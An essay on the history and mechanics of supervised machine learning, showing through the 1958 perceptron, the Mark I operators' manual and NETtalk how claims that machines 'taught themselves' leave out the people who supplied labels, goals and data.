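# How describing machines as self-taught hides the people who supervise them

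## What people supply when a machine learns

Machine learning is the study of programs that get better at a task through data or practice, without a programmer writing out every rule they follow. Since the late 1950s, newspapers, companies and researchers have said that such machines "teach themselves". The phrase is partly true, because a programmer who wants software to tell cats from dogs does not write the rule for telling them apart, and usually could not. The program arrives at a rule by adjusting numbers. But people have normally labelled each picture first, and those labels are the answers the rule has to match.

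*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains why engineers use labeled examples, taking the detection of a "wake word" such as "Alexa" as its case. A microphone takes roughly 44,000 readings a second, and nobody knows how to write a rule that reliably detects the word from those readings. But almost anyone can hear whether a clip contains the word, and people can supply that ability through labels. Developers collect a large number of clips, people label each one yes or no, and a program adjusts its numbers until its answers agree with the labels.

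### One training step

Take the smallest machine that can learn like this. It has two inputs, which are just numbers: say, 1 if a picture has a certain feature and 0 if it lacks it. Each input has a weight, a number that sets how much the input counts. The program multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. If the sum is above a threshold, the output is 1, meaning yes; otherwise the output is 0. Somebody has also attached the correct answer to the example, which engineers call the label or the target. The error is the target minus the output. In one training step the program computes the output for an example, compares it with the target and changes each weight by this rule:

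new weight = old weight + rate × (target − output) × input

The designer picks the rate, a number that sets the size of each correction. When the output is right, the error is 0 and the weights do not change. When the output is 0 and the target is 1, the weights on the active inputs go up, which makes an output of 1 more likely next time; in the opposite case they go down. An input of 0 added nothing to the sum, so its weight does not change. The perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine of the late 1950s, worked this way.

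A machine might start with weights of 0.2 and −0.4, a threshold of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. Its first example has inputs of 1 and 1 and a target of 1. The weighted sum is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which is below the threshold, so the machine outputs 0 instead of 1. The error is 1, so each weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, to 0.7 and 0.1. When the machine gets the same example again, the sum is 0.8 and the output is 1, which matches the target. A person supplied that target, which was not contained in the inputs or the arithmetic.

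One example is not much of a lesson, so add another, with inputs 1 and 0 and a target of 0, and alternate between the two:

| Step | Inputs | Sum | Output | Target | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7, 0.1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.3, 0.1 |
| 5 | 1, 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2, 0.6 |
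| 6 | 1, 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.3, 0.6 |
| 7 | 1, 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | −0.3, 0.6 |
| 8 | 1, 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3, 0.6 |

After five corrections the weights settle at −0.3 and 0.6. Nobody chose those numbers or wrote the rule they amount to, which is to answer yes only when the second feature is present. To that extent the machine did find its own rule. But if someone swaps the two labels, so that the target for 1, 1 is 0 and the target for 1, 0 is 1, the starting weights of 0.2 and −0.4 give the right output for both examples and need no training. Under the original labels, the same weights got both examples wrong. Whether the weights are right depends on the targets a person wrote.

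Large networks have billions of weights in many layers, and their training uses a refinement called gradient descent. A formula called the loss expresses the gap between outputs and targets as a single number. The program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it. The people who run such training seldom know what any one weight does. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he still described a learning machine as having a teacher, but wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

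### Where the signal comes from

Supervision, in the broad sense, is any human input that indicates to a learning system which outputs are right or better than others. Researchers commonly distinguish four kinds of learning by who or what provides the signal.

In supervised learning, the examples come with labels. A lesson from Runestone Academy, a publisher of online textbooks, compares the program to a student using flashcards with a question on the front and the answer on the back. The answers sometimes come from existing records, such as a hospital's record of which patients died within the year. Often they come from annotators, the people who label, rank, write or correct training data, whatever their contract. Some have no contract, as in the case of reCAPTCHA, which Casilli (2025) describes in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*. This web test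 asks visitors to prove they are human by reading text or picking out objects in images. Their answers have also helped improve Google's image recognition and book scanning, and the self-driving technology of its sister company Waymo.

Unsupervised learning uses no labels. A program might sort photographs into groups of similar images, which might turn out to be landscapes, dogs and babies. The signal here is a measure of similarity that the designer chose and the program computes from the photographs. The group of dogs has no name until a person looks at it and gives it one.

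In self-supervised learning, the labels come from the data itself. The program hides part of an example, often the next word of a text, predicts it from the rest and compares the prediction with the original. Stack Overflow's *How self-supervised learning revolutionized natural language processing and gen AI* (2025) describes the labels as already present in the data, with no need for human annotation. That is right about annotation, but people did write the text, though not as an answer key. Developers then often adjust, or "fine-tune", the model for a particular use, and this tends to involve human answers. The language models behind chatbots, for example, are trained first on next-word prediction and then using people's ratings of replies, so "self-supervised" describes only the first stage of their training.

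In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a score, called the reward. Teaching notes from the Gureckis Lab, a psychology group at New York University, compare the reward to a grade, which shows a student how well the test went but not the right answers. In chess, the only certain reward comes at the end, say 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the program has to work out which of its moves led to the result. The score may come from the rules of a game, an automatic check or a person, but in each case it carries little information. Turing pointed out that when a pupil has no other channel to the teacher, the number of rewards and punishments roughly limits how much information the pupil can receive. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing and is hit for every wrong guess.

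### The other decisions

Labels and rewards are the most direct human input, but people supply much more. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list the decisions people must make in developing a typical system: whether to build it at all, which data to collect and keep, how to label them, what architecture to use (the number and arrangement of the artificial neurons), what to optimise, how to evaluate the result and whether to release it. They object that a small number of people make most of these choices. They support that claim more by argument than by measurement, but the list doesn't depend on it.

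The choice of data limits what a program can get right. *Introduction* has the reader imagine a skin-cancer detector whose training images included no black skin, and warns that a program for screening job applicants can perpetuate old injustices without anyone intending it if it learns from past hiring decisions. People also have to clean the data repeatedly, removing duplicates, broken files and wrong labels. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) describes collection, selection, labelling and quality control as a cycle that developers repeat in response to the model's performance, with experts' time in short supply. Software can take over part of the cycle. In "active learning", a program selects the unlabelled images that are likely to improve it most, but an expert still labels them. Somebody also has to choose the selection method, and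 no method is a safe default, because one that beats random selection under some conditions may not under others.

Someone also has to define the categories, deciding for example whether a cartoon cat counts as a cat or whether a joke containing a slur counts as hate speech. Engineers call the settled labels "ground truth", a name that *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues hides their basis in human consensus. According to the paper, domain experts and developers set the definitions, and the annotators who apply them seldom get the chance to question them. The criticism is strongest for social categories such as hate speech. It is much weaker for whether a clip contains the word "Alexa", because competent listeners will mostly agree, though somebody still had to decide whether a mumbled "Alexis" counts.

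A checkers (draughts) program described in 1959 by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, illustrates what it means to set the goal. The program improved with practice, and it scored board positions partly by counting pieces, on the assumption that it is good to have more than the opponent. Samuel wrote that if the sign of that one term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to get rid of one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at giving them away. The experimenter has to set the sign, because the program uses it to judge its play and so cannot correct it through practice.

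People also decide how to test a model and when to stop training it. A program can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold back some of the examples and test it on those. The training recipe in *Introduction* ends with a joking instruction to repeat the steps "until the model is awesome", but people do decide when a model is good enough. Developers can automate the stop, for instance by halting when the score on held-back examples no longer improves, but they still choose the score and the examples.

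### What "learning" means and what "self-taught" adds

Early researchers defined learning by outward behaviour, which is why the word became a technical term even though it may seem wrong for a process that involves so many people. Turing described the learning process as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher or meet some other criterion, and he defined reward and punishment by their effect on what the machine does next, without presupposing feelings. Samuel, whom IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* credits with coining "machine learning", wrote of programming a computer to behave in a way that people would describe as learning in a human or an animal. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts a precedent in behaviourist psychology, which treated the learner's mind as a black box and accepted only observable outputs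 as evidence.

*Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) gives the standard modern definition, often attributed to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in which a program learns if its performance on a given task improves with experience, according to a quantitative measure. The definition doesn't specify the task, the experience or the measure, and people ordinarily supply all three.

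Someone who uses the word this way is making a modest claim that anyone can check. It need not mislead people who know the definition, just as "work" doesn't mislead physicists, who use it to mean the energy that a force transfers in moving an object. Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, makes that comparison and argues that the trouble starts when the term passes into journalism, marketing and politics without its definition. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) similarly warns that people who read that a model "learns" may conclude that it learns through human thought processes. Rehak prefers to write of "configuring" a network, but someone who configures a device normally knows what the settings should be, and nobody in the example above knew in advance that −0.3 and 0.6 would work.

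Both warnings are about reading too much into the machine. Reading the people out is a different mistake, and "learning" on its own does not invite it. Children learn, and most of them have teachers; Rehak includes teachers and coaches in his sketch of what human learning involves. The trouble starts with "self-learning", which he finds even more misplaced, and with its relatives "self-taught" and "taught itself". These words make a claim about the teacher, and it can be any of three claims:

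1. Nobody wrote the rules. This is true of the two-input machine above, whose final weights came out of training.
2. Nobody supplied the right answers. This is true of a program that learns chess only from its wins and losses, and false of the two-input machine.
3. Nobody chose the goal, the data or the test. This would be true of a program that picked its own task, gathered its own material and set its own standard of success. It is false of the checkers program, because Samuel fixed the sign.

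Two cases are hard to classify. People wrote the sentences from which a language model learns to predict the next word, but they were not marking answers, so next-word prediction is fairly described as learning without supplied answers. A person who rates a chatbot's replies is marking answers, even if she never writes the correct reply, so a model that learns from her ratings is not self-taught in that sense. Writers can easily slip from one meaning of "self-taught" to another, because the weakest, that nobody wrote the rules, is true of practically every learning machine. A reader who sees "taught itself" in a headline cannot tell whether the writer meant more than that.

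## The perceptron: what the operator did and what the newspapers reported

On 13 July 1958, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian Magazine. The "brain" was the perceptron, an idea of Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Nobody had built a perceptron yet. Reporters had heard about a simulation of one on an IBM 704, a large general-purpose computer.

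*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how the Office of Naval Research, the US Navy agency that paid for Rosenblatt's project, presented it to the press in Washington, where Rosenblatt gave a demonstration on the Weather Bureau's 704. The program showed the simulated perceptron 100 squares, each at a random spot on the left or the right of a field. In 100 trials, the perceptron identified the correct side 97 times. According to the *Times*, Rosenblatt said it had learned the difference after only thirty or forty squares, almost the way a child learns.

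The newspaper's first report, on 8 July, was mostly about expectations. It said the Navy had revealed the "embryo" of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The *New Yorker* credited the perceptron with "what amounts to original thought" and considered it the first serious rival to the human brain. The magazine also used the word "taught", but about the 704, which people had taught to play chess. None of the passages that Olazaran quotes mentions anyone telling the perceptron which squares are on the left.

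### How the simulated perceptron learned

Somebody almost certainly did tell it. The evidence is an article that Rosenblatt (1958) published that summer in his laboratory's magazine, *Research Trends*. In the opening paragraph he promises a machine that will recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control", but most of the article is about a machine with a trainer.

Sensory points register light and pass signals along randomly chosen connections to association units. These send signals to a response unit, which outputs 1 or 0. In the simplest version, half the association units push the response towards 1 and half towards 0, and the stronger side sets the output. An association unit gains strength whenever it is active, and feedback from the response makes the units on the stronger side gain faster. The machine therefore becomes more likely to repeat whatever answer it gives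 to a picture, right or wrong, and to give the same answer to other pictures that activate many of the same units. The rule in the previous section, which changes the weights only after an error, came two years later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a square and a circle each activate ten association units on each side, and that the two figures share four of the ten. Every unit starts with a strength of 1, and each time a side wins, its active units gain 1. (In Rosenblatt's design the losing side also gains a little, which this example ignores.) The first square produces a tie, 10 against 10, and the response happens to be 1. Then a circle appears. Four of its ten units on the 1 side now have a strength of 2, so that side sends a signal of 14 against 10, and the response is 1 again. The circle's units on the 1 side then gain strength too, so the machine gives the response 1 to every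 later square or circle.

Suppose an experimenter instead holds the response at 0 while the circle is in view. The circle's ten units on the 0 side then gain strength. After that, the 1 side wins by 20 to 14 when a square appears, and the 0 side wins by the same score when a circle appears. The machine can now tell the two shapes apart, and the only change is that a person decided what the second answer should be.

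Rosenblatt writes that the perceptron becomes reliable only after it has seen perhaps 100 to 200 squares, at different places and angles, and a set of circles, while the experimenter forces it to give the right answer to every figure. For a perceptron with 100 association units on each side, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, his theory predicted a 0.92 probability of a correct answer to a figure from the training set and 0.85 for a new one. With unlimited training, both probabilities would converge on 0.887. He cared about the result for new figures because a machine that could only repeat answers it had already received would not be recognising anything.

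Late in the article he adds that a perceptron of this type, which he calls Class C, "could not spontaneously form meaningful classes". If the experimenter leaves it alone, it eventually gives the same response to every input, as in the example.

The promise in the first paragraph therefore rested on a recent theorem about a modified machine, Class C′, in which the strength of every association unit decays at a rate proportional to that strength. According to the theorem, such a machine could be expected to sort the stimuli of any environment into classes by similarity, "without any assistance or training by a human operator". In the previous section's terms, this is a claim of unsupervised learning, meaning that nobody supplied the right answers. Rosenblatt wanted to explain how a brain comes to see two squares as alike, and he gives the spontaneous formation of meaningful classes as the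 main objective of the project, so the claim was not added for publicity.

But when he wrote the article, the 704 had finished testing only the predictions about where Class C ends up, and those tests of an unaided perceptron had confirmed that it fails. The program to investigate Class C′ was still running.

The left-and-right demonstration was very probably a case of forced learning, because an untended Class C machine does not normally settle into two useful classes, and Rosenblatt had no finished results for the other kind. The "experimenter" in a simulation could have been the program itself rather than a person at a switch. A program that places squares at random has a record of where it put them, and could have used that record to force the responses. Someone still had to decide that the task was to tell left from right, and write the instructions that made one response count as correct.

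The headline was true in the weak sense that nobody had written a rule for telling left from right. In the stronger sense, that nobody had supplied the answers, it fitted a machine supported by a theorem but no completed tests. The same confusion appeared that month in the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), read mainly by government agencies and contractors. It reported that simulations of the perceptron had "in each case" shown both an ability to learn what it was shown and "a capability of spontaneously 'teaching itself'". Rosenblatt's article contradicts the second claim. Spontaneous learning was a prediction from the theorem, and the newsletter presented it as an experimental result. The article and the newsletter share several passages almost word for word, including a list of five ways in which the perceptron differed from earlier brain models, so they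 probably drew on the same material from his laboratory.

### Operating the Mark I

Rosenblatt's laboratory later built a perceptron, the Mark I, and its operating instructions leave much less to guesswork. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a camera with 400 light-sensitive cells in a 20-by-20 grid, with 512 association units and eight response units behind it. Each association unit had a small electric motor that turned a potentiometer, much like a volume knob, and the positions of these 512 knobs stored everything the machine had learned. To erase them before a new experiment, the operator turned a reset switch, waited about ten minutes for the motors to fall silent, turned the switch again, waited about another ten minutes, and then carried out a shorter final step.

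Hay and colleagues are matter-of-fact about the trainer. They write that a set of patterns can be classified in many ways, and that if the experimenter wants a particular classification, it can generally be "transferred to the perceptron". They give two procedures for this, and a third for an experimenter who has no particular classification in mind.

In forced learning, the operator shows the machine a pattern, sets a switch beside each response unit to 1 or 0, and presses a button. For up to about a minute, the motors adjust the memory to suit the responses set on the switches, which override the machine's own responses. Then the operator ends the cycle and shows the next pattern.

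The second procedure, error correction, generally led to better learning. Here the machine answers first, and the operator repeats this cycle:

1. Show the machine a pattern.
2. Press the button that lets the association units send their signals to the response units.
3. Look at the response lights and note which are wrong.
4. Turn the switch beside each wrong light to the left.
5. Every few seconds, disconnect the association units and reconnect them, to see whether the answer has changed.
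6. As soon as a response comes out right, return its switch to the middle.
7. When all the responses are right, disconnect the association units again.

Turning the switch in either direction from the middle closed a circuit, which sent a correcting voltage to the motors of the units responsible for the wrong answer. The operator kept the right answer outside the machine, in mind or on a sheet of paper, compared it with the lights, and decided when the correction had gone far enough. An operator who checked too seldom risked over-correcting. In the previous section's formula, this comparison is the term "target − output", which the operator of the Mark I worked out by eye.

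Error correction is also the procedure behind the best-known mathematical result about perceptrons, the convergence theorem. If some setting of its connections would let a perceptron make a given classification, error correction will find such a setting in a finite number of steps, as long as every pattern keeps being presented. Olazaran dates the result to 1960 and reports that it drew considerable interest to the field. It is a theorem about teaching, because someone has already chosen the classification that the machine is to acquire.

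In the third procedure, spontaneous learning, the operator shows a pattern, presses the button, waits, and presses it again, without setting or correcting any answers. For the harder experiments of this sort, the manual recommends memory decay, together with a wiring scheme in which each response unit blocks all those with higher numbers. Some triangles might turn on response 1 and others response 2. Once the machine has seen enough triangles for response 1 to come on every time, response 1 keeps response 2 off. Response 2 then gets no more reinforcement from triangles, its old links with them fade, and it becomes available for another class of pattern. This use of decay helps to explain why Rosenblatt put such weight on a change that he described as seemingly trivial.

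Nobody supplies answers in this procedure, so "taught itself" would be a fair description in that respect. The operator still chooses the patterns, wires the responses, and sets the threshold and the rate of forgetting. Someone also has to look at the resulting classes and decide what, if anything, they represent.

An appendix to the manual describes "automatic training" for long experiments. A slide projector with a timer threw up to 80 patterns onto the light-sensitive cells, changing the pattern every 4 to 60 seconds. The experimenter kept the top row of cells free of patterns. In that part of each slide, somebody had drilled a small hole with a template and a precision electric drill, and the hole's position encoded the slide's class. Light through the hole fell on one particular cell and tripped a relay, which switched all eight response units to the required answer.

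Such a run was still forced learning, because somebody had prepared the answers beforehand at a workbench, and they went through the projector along with the pictures. A visitor would have seen only a projector changing slides and a machine learning from them, with nobody touching it. Labels in modern training data work much like this, since people add them in advance and their work is out of sight by the time the learning starts.

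### What became of spontaneous learning

In his main book, *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), Rosenblatt wrote about unaided learning with more restraint than before. He stated that a perceptron is "never studied in isolation". It always belongs to an experimental system that includes an environment and an experimenter or control mechanism that changes the machine's memory according to fixed rules. He also replaced the term "spontaneous learning system" with the more exact "response-controlled reinforcement", a procedure in which the machine's own response, right or wrong, determines which way its connections change.

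For the basic perceptron, without decay, Rosenblatt repeats the 1958 finding that the first response tends to spread to every other pattern, until all of them fall into one class. He allows two exceptions. Two patterns can end up with different responses if they activate no association units in common, and two classes can also form if the connections start with a mixture of positive and negative strengths. He sees little reason to think that a human observer would find such divisions interesting, since they would tend to be random. He concludes that this type of perceptron can make meaningful distinctions "only under the control of an experimenter", or of some mechanism that can judge whether the responses are correct.

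The first exception leaves a little room for doubt about the 1958 demonstration. Squares on opposite sides of a field fall on different sensory points, so they may activate largely different association units, and left against right is about the easiest distinction a perceptron could learn unaided. Even if it did learn the distinction that way, nothing in the machine could have determined which of its two responses meant "left".

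None of this refutes the theorem of 1958, which was about decaying memory. The book treats that case separately, and also notes that a perceptron whose total connection strength stays constant is likely to do somewhat better without a teacher. But the claim had shrunk since 1958, when adding decay was supposed to be enough to produce a machine that "will form its own concepts". In 1962 Rosenblatt wrote that most weaknesses of the basic type were common to all simple perceptrons, a family that includes machines with decay, and that more satisfactory performance required more complicated networks. Later chapters cover some of these, including perceptrons with a fourth layer of units. He was still pursuing the idea the following year: Rosenblatt (1963), in *Collected Technical Papers*, dealt with four-layer networks and others with connections inside a layer.

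The book also gives an idea of how much the trainer's information helped. In one set of simulations, Rosenblatt compared proper error correction with a version that chose the sign of each correction at random. Someone or something still had to notice each mistake, but the machine then changed in the wrong direction about half the time. With proper correction, all ten simulated perceptrons reached perfect performance within 300 training patterns. With random signs, he stopped the experiment after 2,000 patterns, although his mathematics guaranteed that all ten would eventually have reached perfect performance.

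### Who made the large claims

In the preface to his book, Rosenblatt gives three reasons for the hostility his programme had met. He admits that his early reports lacked mathematical rigour. He also says that many people failed to see that he was modelling the brain rather than inventing a device. Finally, he says that the popular press fell on the 1958 announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cites an Oklahoma newspaper's headline about a "Frankenstein Monster" designed by the Navy.

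He had a case as far as Frankenstein goes. "Teaches itself" is another matter, since the phrase was in the Navy's newsletter and the idea was in the first paragraph of his own article. The other claims divide up less neatly:

| Claim | Who made it, and where |
|---|---|
| It will recognise its surroundings without human training | Rosenblatt, in his article; the Navy, in its newsletter |
| Simulations have shown it "teaching itself" | The Navy, in its newsletter |
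| It will walk, talk and be conscious of its existence | The Navy, according to the *Times* of 8 July |
| Later versions will recognise people and call out their names | Rosenblatt, according to the *Times* of 13 July |
| It is capable of original thought | The *New Yorker*; Rosenblatt wrote of "original ideas" in 1959 |

The claim about consciousness is the hardest of these to attribute. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes to Rosenblatt himself the statement that it "would be possible" to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. The attributions to Rosenblatt and to the Navy may both be right, since a newspaper can easily turn a scientist's statement that something is possible in principle into a report that the Navy expects it.

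Rosenblatt did hedge, but in places that headline writers were unlikely to read. The *Times* quoted him as saying that instant translation of speech would take one more step, and a difficult one. His own article lists a page of possible applications, including automatic pilots and a robot passenger for space flights, then warns that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that practical uses were not near. These hedges were about what the machine would be able to do, while the claim that it would need no training came first and was not hedged.

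Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for funding the perceptron at the Office of Naval Research and took part in the press event, told Olazaran that the Navy and the laboratory had welcomed Rosenblatt's publicity. He said a government organisation has to show the public what it is doing if it wants to keep its support. This doesn't make anyone dishonest, but it does mean that nobody involved had much to gain from telling a reporter that the experimenter still supplied the answers.

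The publicity also sharpened a quarrel among researchers. Rosenblatt's main opponents favoured symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules for a program to apply to symbols. Their best-known spokesman was Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had attended the same high school as Rosenblatt. An unnamed scientist quoted by the historian Pamela McCorduck remembered Rosenblatt as "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". Charles Rosen, who worked on a rival learning machine at Stanford Research Institute, thought Minsky resented seeing an upstart win fame with an approach that Minsky had given up. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do.

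Olazaran does not think the usual account justifies the reaction against the perceptron. In that account, Rosenblatt oversold his machine, the critics exposed it, and the money went elsewhere until the 1980s. Olazaran argues that both camps used colourful rhetoric and that Rosenblatt acknowledged the limits of his machines, as the chapters on spontaneous learning show. In a later paper, he adds that the official version of the dispute grew out of the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. He is predisposed to this reading because he assumes that scientific controversies end through persuasion and gathering allies, never through evidence alone. But the evidence that the camps competed for money does not depend on that assumption. Minsky told him that the perceptron groups had been seeking funds for bigger machines. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind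 the book, and that part of the motive was to stop funds from going to misleading projects.

Both sides received extravagant coverage. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would match an average human being and then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed". Minsky denied having said it, and Rosenblatt had similarly complained about his own press. Rosen, whose group's robot featured in the same article, told Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish and had brought the group plenty of notoriety. Olazaran suspects that it helped with funding.

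The critics, at least in the exchanges that Olazaran reports, did not discuss the teacher missing from the newspaper accounts. Minsky at first doubted Rosenblatt's claim that a perceptron would learn to recognise patterns after a finite number of adjustments. When the claim turned out to be correct, he turned to which patterns the machine could not learn. Both men knew that the theorem assumed someone would supply the classification, and neither had any reason to argue about it. The experts argued loudly for years, but their dispute gave newspaper readers no chance to learn that a person had taught the machine described as self-taught.

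Later accounts differ on who taught the machine. A *Popular Science* retrospective says Rosenblatt "trained" his model to recognise simple patterns. Cornell University, where he spent the rest of his career, published an account of the 1958 demonstration in 2019 that still says the computer "taught itself".

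## NETtalk: a hand-prepared dictionary and a computer that "taught itself"

In the mid-1980s Terrence Sejnowski, a biophysicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Charles Rosenberg, a researcher at Princeton University, trained a neural network called NETtalk to convert English spelling into speech sounds. Neural networks were becoming popular again after some fifteen lean years, and people were again describing them in the language of 1958. In February 1989, Popular Science reported that Sejnowski had played a tape to a crowded lecture hall at Columbia University and introduced it as the recording of a computer that "taught itself to pronounce English text overnight".

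It is much easier to work out who taught NETtalk than who taught the simulated perceptron, because the two researchers behind NETtalk published the design, the training procedure and much of the data. Their diagram of the network even has the word "TEACHER" at the top.

### From letters to sounds

English spelling has rules, but many words break them. The letter a is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have", and the s sounds different in "this" and "is", though both words end in the same two letters. DECtalk, a speech synthesizer that the Digital Equipment Corporation was already selling, handled this with a table of pronunciations for common and irregular words and rules for the rest. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, replaced the table and the rules with a network that learned from examples. They kept the part of DECtalk that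 turns codes for speech sounds, or phonemes, into audible speech, so the voice on the tape was DECtalk's and NETtalk only chose the phonemes.

The network takes in text through a window seven letters wide and produces the phoneme for the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 inputs feed 80 intermediate, or "hidden," units, which feed 26 output units. There are 203 × 80 = 16,240 connections into the hidden layer and 80 × 26 = 2,080 out of it. With one adjustable threshold for each of the 309 units, training has to set 18,629 numbers.

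The example in the diagram is the "c" in "a cat". The window holds a space, "a", a space, "c", "a", "t" and another space, so seven of the 203 input units are on. Each hidden unit adds its threshold to the weights on its connections from those seven, then uses an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−sum), to convert the total into an output between 0 and 1. The output units do the same with the values they receive from the hidden units.

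Twenty-one of the outputs stand for ways of making a sound, such as where the tongue goes and whether the vocal cords vibrate. The other five encode stress and syllable boundaries. For the c in "cat", the right answer is /k/. The "velar" unit should be on, because the back of the tongue touches the soft palate, and so should the "stop" unit, because the flow of air stops for a moment. The "voiced" unit should be off; if it were on, the code would stand for the hard g in "guess".

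Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "voiced" unit gives 0.6 when the target is 0. The program first computes a correction signal:

output signal = (target − output) × slope of the curve

For this curve the slope is output × (1 − output), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the signal is −0.6 × 0.24 = −0.144. The program multiplies the signal by the output of each hidden unit to find how far to move the connecting weight. For a hidden unit with an output of 0.9, the result is about −0.13, so the program lowers the weight, and the next c in the same position will produce a slightly less voiced sound.

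Nobody supplied a target for the hidden units, which is why Rosenblatt's generation had no good way to train them. Back-propagation, the method that Sejnowski and Rosenberg used, works out each hidden unit's share of the blame from the errors it contributed to:

hidden signal = slope × sum of (output signal × connecting weight)

If the weight between this hidden unit and the "voiced" unit is 0.5, the "voiced" unit adds −0.144 × 0.5 = −0.072 to the sum, and the other 25 outputs add their own amounts. The program then uses the hidden unit's signal to adjust the weights from the letters. It ignores any output error smaller than 0.1, averages the corrections over recent letters, and changes the weights at the end of each word.

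Every correction starts from the difference between an output and its target. The paper states that, for each input, the teacher must provide "the correct value of each unit on the output layer", which means 26 values for every letter of text. The teacher therefore did far more than the operator of the Mark I, who had eight switches to set.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in *Perspectives in Memory Research*, warn against taking the word "teacher" too literally. They suggest that an area of the brain that already contains the pronunciations of words could train another area while the spellings are being learned. This is sensible for brains, since a child who knows the word "cat" by ear can check her own attempt to read it. But NETtalk had no such part, and its teacher was a computer file that people had prepared.

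The same chapter explains why the network needed a teacher. A network that learns without one can find structure in its inputs, but not all of that structure matters for a given task, so it needs some feedback about the performance somebody wants. In reading aloud, for example, nothing in the spelling of "cat" indicates what a c sounds like, and seeing more written words would not help.

### The transcript and the dictionary

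Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained their networks on two different texts. The Columbia demonstration used a child's conversation. E. C. Carterette and M. G. Jones had tape-recorded children and adults talking informally and published phonetic transcriptions in 1974. Sejnowski and Rosenberg took the first two pages, 1,024 words from a first-grader (aged about six). So someone had already listened to the child and written down each sound.

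Before a network could learn from the transcript, the researchers had to add stresses. They chose stresses that made the text sound natural when DECtalk played it, so the network's stress outputs were judged against what sounded right to a person. They also had to line up the sounds with the letters. The network produces exactly one sound code per letter, but English words often have more letters than sounds. "Phone" has five letters and three sounds, so they coded it as /f-on-/, with hyphens for the letters that add no sound of their own.

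The other text was a pocket dictionary of about 20,000 words, and its preparation is better documented. *NetTalk Corpus*, the description that accompanies the published data, lists 20,008 words (the 1987 paper gives 20,012) and estimates that creating and testing the database took about 250 person-hours. That is about 45 seconds a word, or six weeks of full-time work for one person. The estimate excludes work on the first-grader's transcript, for which Carterette and Jones had done most of the listening more than ten years earlier.

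A program produced a first draft of the dictionary's phonemes from the spelling of each word. People then checked and corrected the draft extensively against two Webster's dictionaries and a 1966 government study of spelling, and played the results through DECtalk to hear whether they were right. They also had to settle many small questions about which letter should get which sound:

| Word | Code | What people decided |
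|---|---|---|
| asthma | @z--mx | The t and the h are silent |
| pizza | pi!-x | A new symbol, "!", stands for the "ts" sound, and the first z carries it |
| eighth | e---T- | The word has a t sound before its "th", but no letter is free to carry it, so the code leaves it out |
| fjord | ficrd | The j stands for a vowel |

The entry for "eighth" is a deliberate mistake. Webster's gives the word three sounds, but the data includes only two because the network's design required it. A network that learned this entry perfectly would mispronounce the word, and the scoring would count its answer as correct.

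The scoring could also err in the other direction. The child's transcript was inconsistent, since people pronounce the same word differently from one sentence to the next and drop sounds where words meet. Sejnowski and Rosenberg note that adults were about as inconsistent as children. They found that some of the network's errors were corrections of these inconsistencies. In such cases the network was marked wrong for following the regular pattern more consistently than the transcript did.

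### What the network found for itself

On the first-grader's transcript, NETtalk chose 95% of the phonemes correctly after 50 passes through the text. To test whether it had memorised the words, Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave it the next 439 words from the same child without further training, and it got 78% of the phonemes right.

These percentages count phonemes, not words. If the errors fell at random, a score of 78% would leave only about 37% of four-letter words entirely correct. The speech was easier to follow than that suggests, because the network often confused sounds that are nearly alike, such as the "th" in "thesis" and the "th" in "these". The scoring was also fairly lenient, because the program picked the phoneme whose code was closest to the 26 outputs and did not require an exact match.

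The dictionary gave cleaner results. A network with 120 hidden units reached 98% on the 1,000 most common English words, then scored 77% on the whole dictionary before any training on the rest of it. Five passes through the dictionary raised that to 90%. *NetTalk Corpus* reports later experiments in which Sejnowski widened the window to eleven letters and trained a network on 18,000 of the words until it got 94% of their phonemes right. It then scored 92% on the 2,000 words it had not seen, so very little of its performance depended on having been trained on a particular word.

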